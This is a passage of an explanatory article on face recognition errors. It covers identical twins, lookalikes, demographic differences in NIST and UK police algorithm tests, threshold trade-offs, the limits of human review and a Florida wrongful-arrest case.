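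The NIST figure is closer to a police search, where one threshold applies to everybody and the police may not know that a suspect has a twin. The Celeb Twins figure shows how much the embeddings could help an investigator who knows there is a twin to rule out. Even then, the best network would misclassify about one pair in four.

### Erasing a mole

People often tell twins apart by their moles, freckles and scars. In 43 of the 80 sets, one twin had a mark that could distinguish the two. Zang and colleagues tested whether the ArcFace network used such marks.

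Tamera Mowry has a mark below her left eye, and her twin sister Tia does not. The researchers edited Tamera's 12 pictures to remove the mark, changing nothing else, and compared them with Tia's again. If the network had been using the mark, the sisters' embeddings should now have been closer together, but the distances between them hardly changed. The embedding of each edited picture was also almost the same as that of the original. The researchers got the same result with two other pairs of twins, the Hassans and the Kaczyńskis.

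The way face recognition networks are trained may explain why they confuse similar-looking people. Identical twins probably make up far less than 1% of the people in a training set, so a network would gain almost nothing by learning to notice moles. Engineers also commonly add a mirror image of each training picture. A mole on the left cheek in one picture is then on the right in the other, which teaches the network to ignore which side it is on. Many testers also average the embeddings of a picture and its mirror image.

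To test the effect of mirroring, the researchers trained the network again without mirrored pictures and stopped averaging the embeddings. Accuracy rose two points to 78.6%, a gain well within the margin of error. The Mowry sisters became slightly harder to separate, as the overlap between the distances for same-person and different-person pairs grew from 6 pairs of pictures to 11.

The collection included seven sets of "mirror twins", in which one twin is left-handed and the other right-handed and some features may be reversed. The overlap shrank for three of these sets, grew for three and stayed the same for one. The two largest changes were reductions, so a few mirror twins may have a usable difference between the left and right sides of their faces. Removing the mirrored pictures does not teach a network to use moles if its training still does not reward this.

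### Methods built for twins

Researchers had already tried to measure such small differences directly. Le and colleagues built a twin recogniser that finds the right pair before the right twin. It used a variant of LDA called local Fisher discriminant analysis. Ordinary LDA pulls all the pictures in a class together, while the local version pulls together only those that are already near each other. One class can therefore keep several separate clusters, which suits a class made up of two people. The method then looked for differences in the furrows around the eyes, nose and mouth, which develop with age. Bowyer and Flynn (2016) report results as high as 96% for this approach on pictures from the Twins Days festival.

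Juefei-Xu and Savvides combined another extension of LDA with measurements of how the left half of a face differs from the right. Sami, Soleymani and colleagues (2022) report in *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* that this method recognised 48.5% of true matches when it accepted only one false match in 1,000. At that setting, it would miss more than half the people a police force was looking for.

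Evidence on facial marks is mixed. Srinivas and colleagues matched the positions of marks on festival pictures and, according to Zang and colleagues, found equal error rates of about 24% to 35%. An equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Brahmbhatt and colleagues (2026) reached 96% accuracy with a network that detects marks, but they chose the best picture of each person and tested only 74 sets of twins. Researchers also disagree about how distinctive marks are. Parde, Strehle and colleagues (2022), in *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, cite a finding that twins' marks are correlated, whereas Zang and colleagues say that twins generally do not have marks in the same places.

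*AHAN* (Nguyen, 2026) combines several of these ideas in one network. It uses attention, a technique that lets a network compare every part of a picture with every other part and weight some more heavily than others. One branch processes the whole face, another examines the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw at several levels of detail, and a third compares the left half of the face with a flipped copy of the right. In training, a person's picture is sometimes mixed with one of their twin, so that the network has to learn what distinguishes the two.

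AHAN classified 92.3% of twin pairs correctly, compared with 88.9% for an ArcFace network. Mixing in the twin seems to have mattered most, since adding that step alone raised a basic network's accuracy from 81.2% to 89.9%. This is much weaker evidence than the Celeb Twins figures, because the test used only 29 pairs of twins, all from the same festival collection as the training pictures. Nguyen also reports true accept rates for a harder test, but these can only be calculated from pairs of pictures of the same person, and the test supposedly contained none. The method often failed when the lighting was extreme or the pictures came from different years, both common in police work.

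Older systems could sometimes separate twins that modern networks confuse. *Distinguishing Identical Twins by Face Recognition* (Phillips, Flynn and colleagues, 2011) tested three leading algorithms on 126 pairs of twins with pictures from a single day and 24 pairs with pictures taken a year apart. Sami and colleagues review studies from that period, in which software could often tell twins apart in studio pictures but did worse when the lighting or expression changed, and worse still when the pictures were taken a year apart. Parde and colleagues suggest that two commercial systems did well on studio pictures because they used fine texture.

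Many networks now lose that texture because, as Hanaoka and colleagues point out, they shrink or compress pictures before processing them, to save time. A patented 2004 method could tell twins apart by comparing skin texture, and 120 pixels between the eyes was enough. The festival portraits typically have about 800, but the immigration pictures have a median of 42, and a blurred CCTV still may have only five or six. A method that compares pores could therefore help with good custody photographs but not with the images that police most often struggle with.

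Training on more twins might also help, but there may not be enough of them. Experience with sunglasses and beards suggests that about 20% of the people in a training set should have the relevant feature. Zang and colleagues calculate that, for two widely used collections, this would mean 60,000 to 200,000 sets of twins. They asked AI image generators to create some. Grok and ChatGPT produced twins whose pictures overlapped almost completely, so there was no difference to learn, and Gemini did not produce the images. The FBI, working with West Virginia University, tests algorithms on real twins. According to Identity Week's *FBI evaluates next gen AI biometrics through long term twins research*, participation is voluntary and the bureau does not use the pictures in criminal investigations.

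Police who know that a suspect has an identical twin can use other evidence, such as fingerprints. Sami and colleagues cite a study of 94 pairs of identical twins in which a fingerprint system was only slightly less accurate than usual.

### How well people tell twins apart

People can tell identical twins apart well if they take their time. Biswas, Bowyer and Flynn (2011), in *A Study of Face Recognition of Identical Twins by Humans*, showed volunteers pairs of frontal pictures and asked whether each pair showed one person or twins. With unlimited time, 25 volunteers averaged 93% correct, with individual scores from 78% to 100%. With only two seconds per pair, the average was 79%. For faces of unrelated people, two seconds is generally as good as unlimited time. The volunteers cited moles, scars or freckles for over 40% of the pairs they got right and only 15% of those they got wrong.

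Parde and colleagues made the task harder by turning the head in one picture and cropping away most of the hair. Half the pairs also mixed indoor and outdoor light. Each of 87 students rated 120 pairs. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a student rated a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect performance.

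| Second picture | Unrelated people | Identical twins |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 0.969 | 0.874 |
| Turned 45 degrees | 0.933 | 0.691 |
| Turned 90 degrees | 0.869 | 0.652 |

A deep network had an AUC of 0.96 on twins and 1 on unrelated people, and matched or beat nearly all the students at every angle. These results are consistent with NIST's because AUC does not depend on a particular threshold. An algorithm can give most pairs of twins slightly lower similarity scores than most same-person pairs and still score nearly all of both above a threshold set to reject strangers.

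The students had no special training, and Zang and colleagues think professional face examiners would almost certainly have done better. But the network was also older than the best current ones. Practice also helps. In an experiment by Stevenage, 19 people learned to name a particular pair of twins, and afterwards rated pictures of the two as less alike. In another, by Martini and colleagues, 10 pairs of twins who saw faces for only 30 milliseconds were no better at recognising themselves than at recognising their twin.

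### Unrelated lookalikes

Most false matches in a police search involve people who are not related. To find out how often unrelated people look as alike as identical twins, Sami and colleagues calculated the average score that FaceNet, a face recognition network, gave to pairs of twins. They then compared 15,455 unrelated people with one another, and only about one comparison in 300,000 reached that average.

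The rate depends heavily on the software. On a smaller collection, one commercial algorithm gave twin-like scores to 0.058% of comparisons between unrelated people, about 170 times as many as FaceNet did on the same pictures. The researchers also trained a separate network to measure how alike two faces look, regardless of who they are. By that measure, 39.8% of the 15,455 people had at least one lookalike as similar as an average pair of twins, and 1.5% had one as similar as the closest quarter of twin pairs. The number of people who have a double therefore depends on how alike two faces must be and on which system measures the likeness.

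Rare resemblances become common in a large collection because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. A collection of 15,455 people contains about 119 million pairs, and one of a million people contains 500 billion. If one pair in 300,000 are lookalikes, the smaller collection has about 400 such pairs and the larger one 1.7 million. Each person would have, on average, about three lookalikes in a gallery of a million people and about 60 in one the size of the Police National Database. These figures are rough. About 72% of the people in the smaller collection were white and 60% were in their twenties, and Sami and colleagues warn that it was too small to show how common lookalikes are in the general population.

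A search also picks out the closest lookalike. Suppose strangers' scores against one probe follow a bell curve. About one stranger in a thousand scores more than 3.1 standard deviations above the average, one in a million more than 4.8, and one in 19 million more than 5.3. The larger the gallery, the more the best wrong match resembles the person in the probe. A strong resemblance in the top candidate is therefore weaker evidence than the same resemblance in a suspect whom police found some other way. This resemblance can mislead the officer who reviews the result.

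Software and people do not always agree on who looks alike. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared the judgements of 177 people with those of 10 networks. People and networks broadly agreed about pairs of pictures of the same person, but disagreed strikingly about which different people resembled each other. Sami and colleagues also found pairs that a commercial algorithm scored highly but their own similarity network rated well below twins. Parde and colleagues found more agreement between a network and student raters. In six of their nine combinations of viewpoint and type of pair, the network's scores correlated with the students' ratings, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.63.

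The disagreement matters to police because a reviewer can easily reject a false match that looks nothing like the suspect. The dangerous false matches are with people who look like the suspect to both the software and the reviewer.

Some resemblance between strangers has a genetic basis. *Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities* (Joshi, Rigau and colleagues, 2022) used face recognition to select pairs of unrelated lookalikes, then compared their biology. The pairs shared many genetic variants but differed in DNA methylation, the chemical marks that affect how genes work, and in their microbiomes, the microbes living in and on the body. People with common ancestry share more variants, so lookalikes are not spread evenly through a population. Unrelated lookalikes still have different DNA overall, so an ordinary DNA test can tell them apart, which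 it cannot do for identical twins.

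## Error rates by ethnicity, sex and age

Face recognition systems make most of their false matches between people of the same sex and similar age, with ancestors from the same part of the world. False matches are also far more common in some of these groups than in others. With many algorithms, a search for a Black or Asian woman who is not in the gallery is several times, and sometimes a hundred times, more likely to return a false match than a search for a white man who is not in it.

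### Missed matches and false matches

Missed matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes two ways a poor picture can affect one group more than another. Too little light hides detail in dark skin and too much washes out fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or very short people at an angle. False matches come mainly from resemblance between faces, so they occur even in perfect photographs.

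A missed match usually benefits the person police are looking for and harms victims and the public. A false match harms an innocent person, either a passer-by in a live deployment or someone whose custody photograph came up in a retrospective search instead of the suspect's.

Most face recognition systems cannot adjust to the person in the probe image, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, so one similarity threshold normally applies to everyone. If comparisons between different people score higher in one group than in another, the same threshold produces more false matches in the first group.

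NIST lists confusing face "analysis" with face recognition among the common faults in news reports on the subject. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial face analysis programs misclassified the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Those programs sort single photographs into two categories and never compare one face with another, so 34.7% is not a rate of misidentification.

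### What NIST has measured

In December 2019, NIST published a study of demographic differences in face recognition errors. It tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. NIST reported that false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while the rates of missed matches often varied by a factor of less than 3.

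In good visa-style photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In US police photographs, they were most common among American Indians, and also common among Black and Asian people. They were more common among women than men, and among children and elderly people than middle-aged adults. NIST (2019) found that some algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, reversing part of the pattern.

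Those algorithms are now at least seven years old. In slides with results up to 2026, Grother describes broad gains in accuracy and warns of the risk of continuing to use old algorithms. Some developers have also worked to reduce the differences in error rates between groups. But according to NIST's explanation of its leaderboard, last updated in December 2025, the leading algorithms' error rates still generally differ between groups.

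For that leaderboard, NIST uses 858,098 visa-style photographs to search a gallery of 727,975 pictures from border crossings. It sorts people into eight groups by sex and four regions of birth. Country of birth stands in for ethnicity, so NIST chose countries with little recent migration from other continents.

Error rates vary greatly between algorithms. In one of NIST's examples, a search for an East Asian woman who was not in the database wrongly returned someone 1 time in 16, compared with about 1 time in 1,300 for an Eastern European man. In another, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. But NIST also describes an algorithm whose rates stayed within three times the rate for Eastern European women, so large gaps are not inevitable.

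These rates also depend on who is in the gallery. If FMRᵢⱼ is the false match rate between a person in group i and a person in group j, and nⱼ is the number of people from group j in the gallery, then for small rates

FPIRᵢ ≈ Σ over groups j, of FMRᵢⱼ × nⱼ

NIST illustrates this with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. In this example, the algorithm falsely matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, and it never matches a woman with a man. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then about 20% (20,000/100,000) for a woman who is not in the gallery and 0.8% (80,000/10,000,000) for a man who is not in it. The rate for women is 25 times as high, although they make up only a fifth of the gallery.

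The same formula helps to interpret NIST's results. NIST reports an FPIR about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian, 27,994 Eastern European and 10,675 West African women. Dividing each group's FPIR by its number in the gallery gives a false match rate per comparison about 60 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 50 times as high for West African women. Nearly all of the tenfold gap between 200 and 19 therefore comes from the make-up of the gallery. NIST warns that its FPIR figures do not carry over to other galleries for this reason.

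False match rates can be very high for some combinations of sex, age and origin. For one algorithm that compares faces in pairs, NIST set the threshold to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. If a gallery held 100 Nigerian women over 65, a search for another who was not in it would return a wrong person about three times in four, assuming independent comparisons.

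### The British tests

The National Physical Laboratory has tested four algorithms for British police with the same volunteers: NEC's (2023), Cognitec's and IDEMIA's (both 2025) and Corsight's (2026). The 401 volunteers were aged 12 to 76, and 168 were White, 111 Black, 98 Asian and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The gallery held about 180,000 custody images, with roughly 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and White women and men). Each group therefore had about the same number of chances to match falsely with its own members, so a difference in the results points to the algorithm rather than the gallery.

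Cognitec's version 5.5, which searches the Police National Database, produced very large differences. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery, about ten per volunteer. The table shows how the FPIR and the true positive identification rate (TPIR) changed with the threshold.

| Group | FPIR at 0.7 | FPIR at 0.8 | FPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.8 | TPIR at 0.9 |
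|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0% | 0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for Black volunteers was more than 100 times that for White volunteers. The exact ratio is unreliable because the margin of error for the White rate is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that the rate came from a single volunteer. The difference is still far too large to be due to chance. The FPIR was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, but nearly all of that gap came from Black women.

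Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the ethnic gap in false matches, because there were none, but it opened a gap in missed matches. The software missed the match in one in six searches for Black men and one in a hundred for Asian men.

The results by age seem to contradict NIST's. At a threshold of 0.8, volunteers aged 42 or over had an FPIR of 0.1%, against 5.2% for those in their twenties, whereas NIST found the highest false match rates among people over 65. But NIST compared people of the same age group. In the British gallery, three-quarters of the people were 40 or younger, so an older volunteer had few people of the same age to match with.

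The laboratory also worked out whose custody photographs would come up by mistake if police searched for people in proportion to arrests in England and Wales. It used a threshold of 0.7 and searches for people not in the gallery.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
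| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

When the laboratory assumed equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top matches and White men 4%. It concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. Both the choice and the algorithm matter here, since Asian men's share of the wrong matches was almost four times their share of arrests.

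### The Police National Database dispute

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, after a review by the laboratory found that the database's software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias.

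It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that gave a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change had reduced bias by race, age and sex, but said that it had turned "a once effective tactic" into one of limited benefit. At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, the same fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match each month.

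Wilding and Boffey do not report how many leads turned out to be right at each threshold, so these figures do not show how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered TPIR by about eight percentage points, far less than the 42-point fall that police saw. Most of the lost leads must therefore have been either wrong people, or the right people in pictures so poor that their scores were low.

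Neither the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, nor the council would disclose the threshold now in use. When the Home Office published the Cognitec results in late 2025, it said the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". How often those circumstances arise in practice depends on the threshold. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

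The problem predates the 2024 review. The Home Office updated the algorithm in 2021, and its tests a year later found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives among women and differences between racial groups. In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) takes this finding from the Guardian's account of the inspectors' report.

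### "No statistically significant bias"

The Home Office has bought a replacement from IDEMIA and says it has "no statistically significant bias". A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Significance therefore depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the difference, so even a large difference may not be significant in a small test.

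IDEMIA's algorithm performed well on clear photographs in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Correct matches always scored at least 3,981, and wrong matches never scored more than 3,051. Any threshold between those scores gave no errors, so error rates did not differ between groups.

Outside that range, differences appeared. At a threshold of 2,010, the FPIR was 6.6% for Black volunteers and 3.5% for White ones, a difference that was not significant. It was again highest for Black women, at 9.1%. IDEMIA's roughly twofold gap in false matches between Black and White volunteers was still much smaller than Cognitec's, which was more than a hundredfold. At a threshold of 7,727, far above the best range, the TPIR was 90.2% for Black women and 98.3% for Asian men, and the differences between groups were significant.

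The range of thresholds that gave no errors may disappear in a larger gallery. In the test, the threshold had to rise by about 145 points to halve the FPIR. The Police National Database is about 105 times the size of the test gallery, or nearly seven doublings, so the highest score for an incorrect match might rise by about 1,000 points, to just above the lowest score for a correct match. This rough estimate assumes that the software does not adjust its scores for gallery size. The overlap would matter little for clear photographs, since 99% of correct matches scored above 6,040, but poor CCTV images could lower the scores of correct matches much further.

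The claim is weaker for Corsight's live system, because the test produced so few errors at the thresholds that police use. The National Physical Laboratory measured these rates with a watchlist of 180,000:

| Threshold | False alerts | Volunteers involved | FPIR, Black | FPIR, White | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.12% | 5.02% |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 1.71% | 0% | 2.67% |
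| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.54% | 0% | 0.83% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.18% | 0% | 0.33% |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The laboratory found the differences in FPIR significant at thresholds of 50 and below, but not at 55. At 55, three people set off false alerts: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The group averages imply that the woman set off five of the seven alerts, in about half of her ten walks past the cameras, and that each man set off one.

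Only three people were involved in false alerts, too few for the test to have much chance of detecting a difference between ethnic groups. Three people picked at random from the 401 volunteers would include no White people about 20% of the time, so the actual result does not show whether error rates differ. Even if all three had been Black, the difference would not have been significant by a simple count of people, because three people picked at random from the Black and White volunteers would all be Black about 6% of the time.

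The lower thresholds are more informative because they produce more errors. At 40, the FPIR was 7.0% for Black volunteers and 0.3% for White ones, a ratio of 23. At 45, the ratio was 29. These figures give no evidence that the ratio shrinks as the threshold rises. The result at 55 is better read as a sign that false alerts were rare for everyone and that the test was too small to show how they were distributed.

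The laboratory calls an algorithm equitable if any significant difference between groups is too small to matter in practice, so its verdict can change with the length of the watchlist. At a threshold of 50 with 18,000 people on the watchlist, it expects false alerts for 1 in 375 Black women who walk past. This is above the College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 in 1,000, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable. With 1,800 people on the watchlist, the expected rate is about 1 in 3,700, and the laboratory judged the same algorithm equitable at the same threshold, although the relative gap between groups had not changed. With 18,000 people and a threshold of 55, the rate for Black women would be about 1 in 1,200, just inside the limit.

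The same caution applies to the 2023 test of NEC's software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (Science & Technology in Policing, 2023) reports no variation between groups in retrospective searches or searches from an officer's phone. For live cameras, it reports only that differences between groups were not statistically significant at some settings.

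### Why the groups differ

Training data is the best-supported explanation for differences in false match rates. A network trained on few people from a group learns less about how to tell them apart, which NIST says can raise similarity scores across the whole group. The strongest evidence is that NIST found in 2019 that the usual pattern of higher false match rates for East Asian faces was reversed in some algorithms from China, which were probably trained on many more of those faces. This would be hard to explain if East Asian faces were simply more alike. More varied training data might not be enough, because developers have not generally trained their algorithms to equalise false match rates, according to NIST.

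Exposure and skin tone can explain missed matches, but they explain false matches poorly. Canmetin and colleagues criticised NIST for using pictures whose quality is too high. In its explanation of the leaderboard, NIST replies that the large differences in false matches appear in well-lit frontal portraits, so poor pictures are not needed to produce them. It adds that poor quality could widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm, and that researchers do not yet fully understand this effect.

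The British results also cannot be explained simply by cameras capturing dark skin poorly. At a threshold of 0.9, Cognitec missed Black men most often, even though the photographs were clear. In Corsight's street test, at a threshold of 55, TPIR was highest for Black men (94%) and lowest for White men (86%). That difference was not statistically significant, and it may be partly because more Black volunteers took part on the day with the best results.

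Hairstyles seem to account for part of the gap in error rates between women and men. Vítor Albiero, Kevin Bowyer and colleagues reported in 2021 that women's higher rate of missed matches largely disappeared when the test pictures showed equal amounts of face, because long hair covers part of the face more often in women. Balancing the use of make-up narrowed the gap further. But hair did not explain women's higher false match rate. The embeddings of different women were closer together than those of different men, which suggests that women's faces are harder for the networks to tell apart.

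Even slightly greater similarity within a group can cause many more false matches. Suppose similarity scores between strangers follow a bell curve, and the average is half a standard deviation higher in group B than in group A. The table gives each group's false match rate at three thresholds, measured in standard deviations above group A's average.

| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
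| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 160 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 290,000 | 12 |

A stricter threshold reduces false matches in both groups but increases the ratio between them. With Cognitec, the laboratory also found that raising the threshold made wrong candidates rarer for every group but increased the imbalance between groups.

The make-up of the gallery could narrow or widen the gap. If the 19 million images in the Police National Database followed the pattern of arrests, about 13 million would show White men and 190,000 Black women. That is about 440 times as many White men as in the laboratory's gallery, but only six times as many Black women. At the same threshold, false matches would be more common for both groups than in the test, but the gap would be much narrower. If a force's gallery were full of young Black men from one city, the gap would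 widen instead.

### What a suitable threshold costs

Police and the Home Office reply that a suitable threshold removes this gap. NIST similarly recommends setting the threshold by the group with the most false matches, rather than by an average over everyone. It also advises buyers to test the system themselves, because a supplier may have chosen its recommended threshold using a different mix of people.

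With live cameras, a higher threshold moderately increases missed matches. Raising Corsight's threshold from 50 to 63 removed all the false alerts in the test but lowered the TPIR from 91.7% to 83.1%, so police would miss about nine more of every 100 wanted people who walked past. The laboratory found no significant difference between groups in missed matches at 61 or above, though its test could detect only large differences.

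With Cognitec, the most cautious threshold leads to more missed matches and does not make error rates equal across groups. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the TPIR from 99.0% to 91.9% overall, but from 98.9% to 83.0% for Black men. At 0.85, the FPIR was 0.2% and the TPIR 97.4%, which looks like a reasonable compromise for clear photographs. Black women still had nearly all the false matches at that setting, with an FPIR of 1.2%.

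A better algorithm can reduce both false matches and missed matches by moving the scores of right and wrong matches further apart, as IDEMIA's did. Changing the threshold on an existing algorithm reduces one error but increases the other. This trade-off is worst for poor images, and the inspectors found that some users had submitted blurred ones. None of the laboratory's tests gives error rates by ethnicity, sex or age for the CCTV stills that detectives search with.

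## Human review and wrongful arrests

Police forces say a false match should harm nobody because a person checks it before anyone acts. In Britain, an investigator sends the image to a colleague trained to use face recognition, and the software returns a list of candidates. According to POST, an operator then verifies the matches and passes them to the investigating officer. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that police take no further action until trained officers have carefully reviewed the results.

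An officer's review of face recognition matches becomes less effective as the software improves, because a larger share of the remaining false matches are lookalikes who can fool the officer too. The Federation of American Scientists therefore considers human review insufficient. The software is often more accurate than the person checking it, and it makes its mistakes on the hardest cases.

### What 801 reviewers accepted

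Edakoth and colleagues measured how many false matches human reviewers fail to catch. They set each of four commercial algorithms to false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. These four thresholds define three bands of false matches, from least to most convincing. For each algorithm, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people from each band, excluding twins.

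The 801 volunteers had no training in comparing faces. Each saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain the people were different to absolutely certain they were the same. They had no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes.

The table shows how often reviewers accepted photos of two different people as the same person, counting "not sure" as a rejection. The figures for single algorithms are calculated from the researchers' published accuracy and bias measures for each.

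| False match rate | All reviewers | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 6% | 7% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 16% | 24% | 29% | 17% |

In the strictest band, algorithm C's false matches fooled reviewers nearly twice as often as those of A or D, although the four algorithms were about equally accurate on their own. Each algorithm's figure rests on only three pairs of faces, so one very convincing pair could change the ranking. The jump in the strictest band is more reliable because all four algorithms show it.

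Reviewers also recognised only 67% of the same-person pairs. These pairs were difficult too, because the researchers had picked the true matches that scored lowest while still passing the strictest threshold. Human review can therefore miss about a third of such matches, even though the software had got them right.

A reviewer's "yes" is less reliable in the strictest band. Suppose half of the candidates who reach a reviewer are the right person. If reviewers accept 67% of the right candidates and 8.5% of the wrong ones, 89% of the candidates they accept are right. If they instead accept 21% of the wrong ones, that share falls to 76%.

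A strict threshold is still safer overall. Of a million comparisons between different people, about 900 fall in the loosest band, of which reviewers would let through about 77. Only nine fall in the strictest band, of which reviewers would let through about two. But it is dangerous to assume that human review is equally strong at every threshold.

Most of the study's limits suggest that police reviewers face a harder task than the volunteers did. The pictures were frontal and evenly lit, unlike CCTV stills. The collection was also far smaller than a national database, and Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse on false matches rarer than one in a million. Three-quarters of the volunteers' pairs showed different people, which may have helped them by nudging them towards answering "different".

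The volunteers also judged one pair at a time, whereas a detective may receive a list. If a reviewer separately judges ten lookalikes, none of them the right person, with an 8.5% chance of accepting each, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59%. This is only a rough guide because real reviewers compare candidates with one another, but a longer list gives them more chances to make a mistake.

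### Training and deference

Edakoth and colleagues note that forensic face examiners, and "super-recognisers" with an unusual natural ability, compare unfamiliar faces more accurately than other people. Examiners learn to set aside their overall impression and compare faces feature by feature. Not all training works, but even novices improve when an instructor tells them to concentrate on particular features. Many organisations that use face recognition give reviewers neither formal training nor enough time for a feature-by-feature comparison.

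Professional examiners also make mistakes. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a court filing, puts their average error rate on simulated face recognition tasks at about 30%. Lawyers suing the police chose that figure, and it comes from a different task, so it does not show that examiners are worse than the 801 volunteers.

The volunteers never learned what the software had decided, whereas an officer usually does. In earlier experiments that Edakoth and colleagues cite, people who worked with an algorithm sometimes overrode its correct decisions and sometimes missed its mistakes, especially when the pictures were poor. Barragan and colleagues found in 2022 that an algorithm's decision influenced people more when the faces wore masks. Hua, Hancock and Carragher found in 2025 that time pressure also made people rely more on the software. Police often work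 with partly hidden faces and little time.

One remedy is to have a reviewer and the software compare the faces independently and then combine the results, which can be more accurate. This is hard to do in a search, because the software selects the pictures the reviewer sees. A police force could still hide the score and ranking until the reviewer has written down a judgement.

### One arrest, step by step

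The ACLU filed its complaint on behalf of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida. The complaint gives one side's account, although it quotes police notes and the warrant.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She phoned her mother, and he left. The next morning an officer watched the security footage and apparently photographed the screen with his phone. The pictures were low-resolution and showed the man's face turned to one side and partly in shadow.

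The restaurant manager told the lead investigator that the man was a regular customer. A search of local booking photographs identified nobody, so the investigator sent the pictures to neighbouring forces. On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that he had run them through a face recognition program. The investigator noted "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away.

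A similarity score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the pictures show the same person. It also means little without the other candidates' scores, since the next candidate might have scored 60% or 92%. Dillon's lawyers allege that the sergeant did not mention the number of candidates, their scores or the poor quality of the probe image.

The investigator phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Face recognition networks can miss such a mark, but a human reviewer can look for it. According to the ACLU of Florida's original filing, *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the investigator never checked the footage for the scar.

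On 10 January 2024, another officer showed the manager six photographs. She picked Dillon's and wrote that she was 100% sure, although the incident had happened more than two months earlier and she had been busy with other work at the time. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. Two days later, an analyst found that licence-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

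No one worked on the case again until 31 July, when the investigator requested a warrant. The request cited the 93% match and the line-up but left out the plate search, Dillon's denial, the distance from his home and the manager's description of the man as a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. Dillon spent the night in jail, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October. Dillon's lawyers believe that the man in the footage had ordered through an app or website, and that police never asked McDonald's for the account details.

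Jacksonville Beach police commented only that the State Attorney's Office decides whether to proceed with a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose sergeant had run the search, said if anyone offered a face recognition hit as grounds for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office.

### Why the line-up repeated the match

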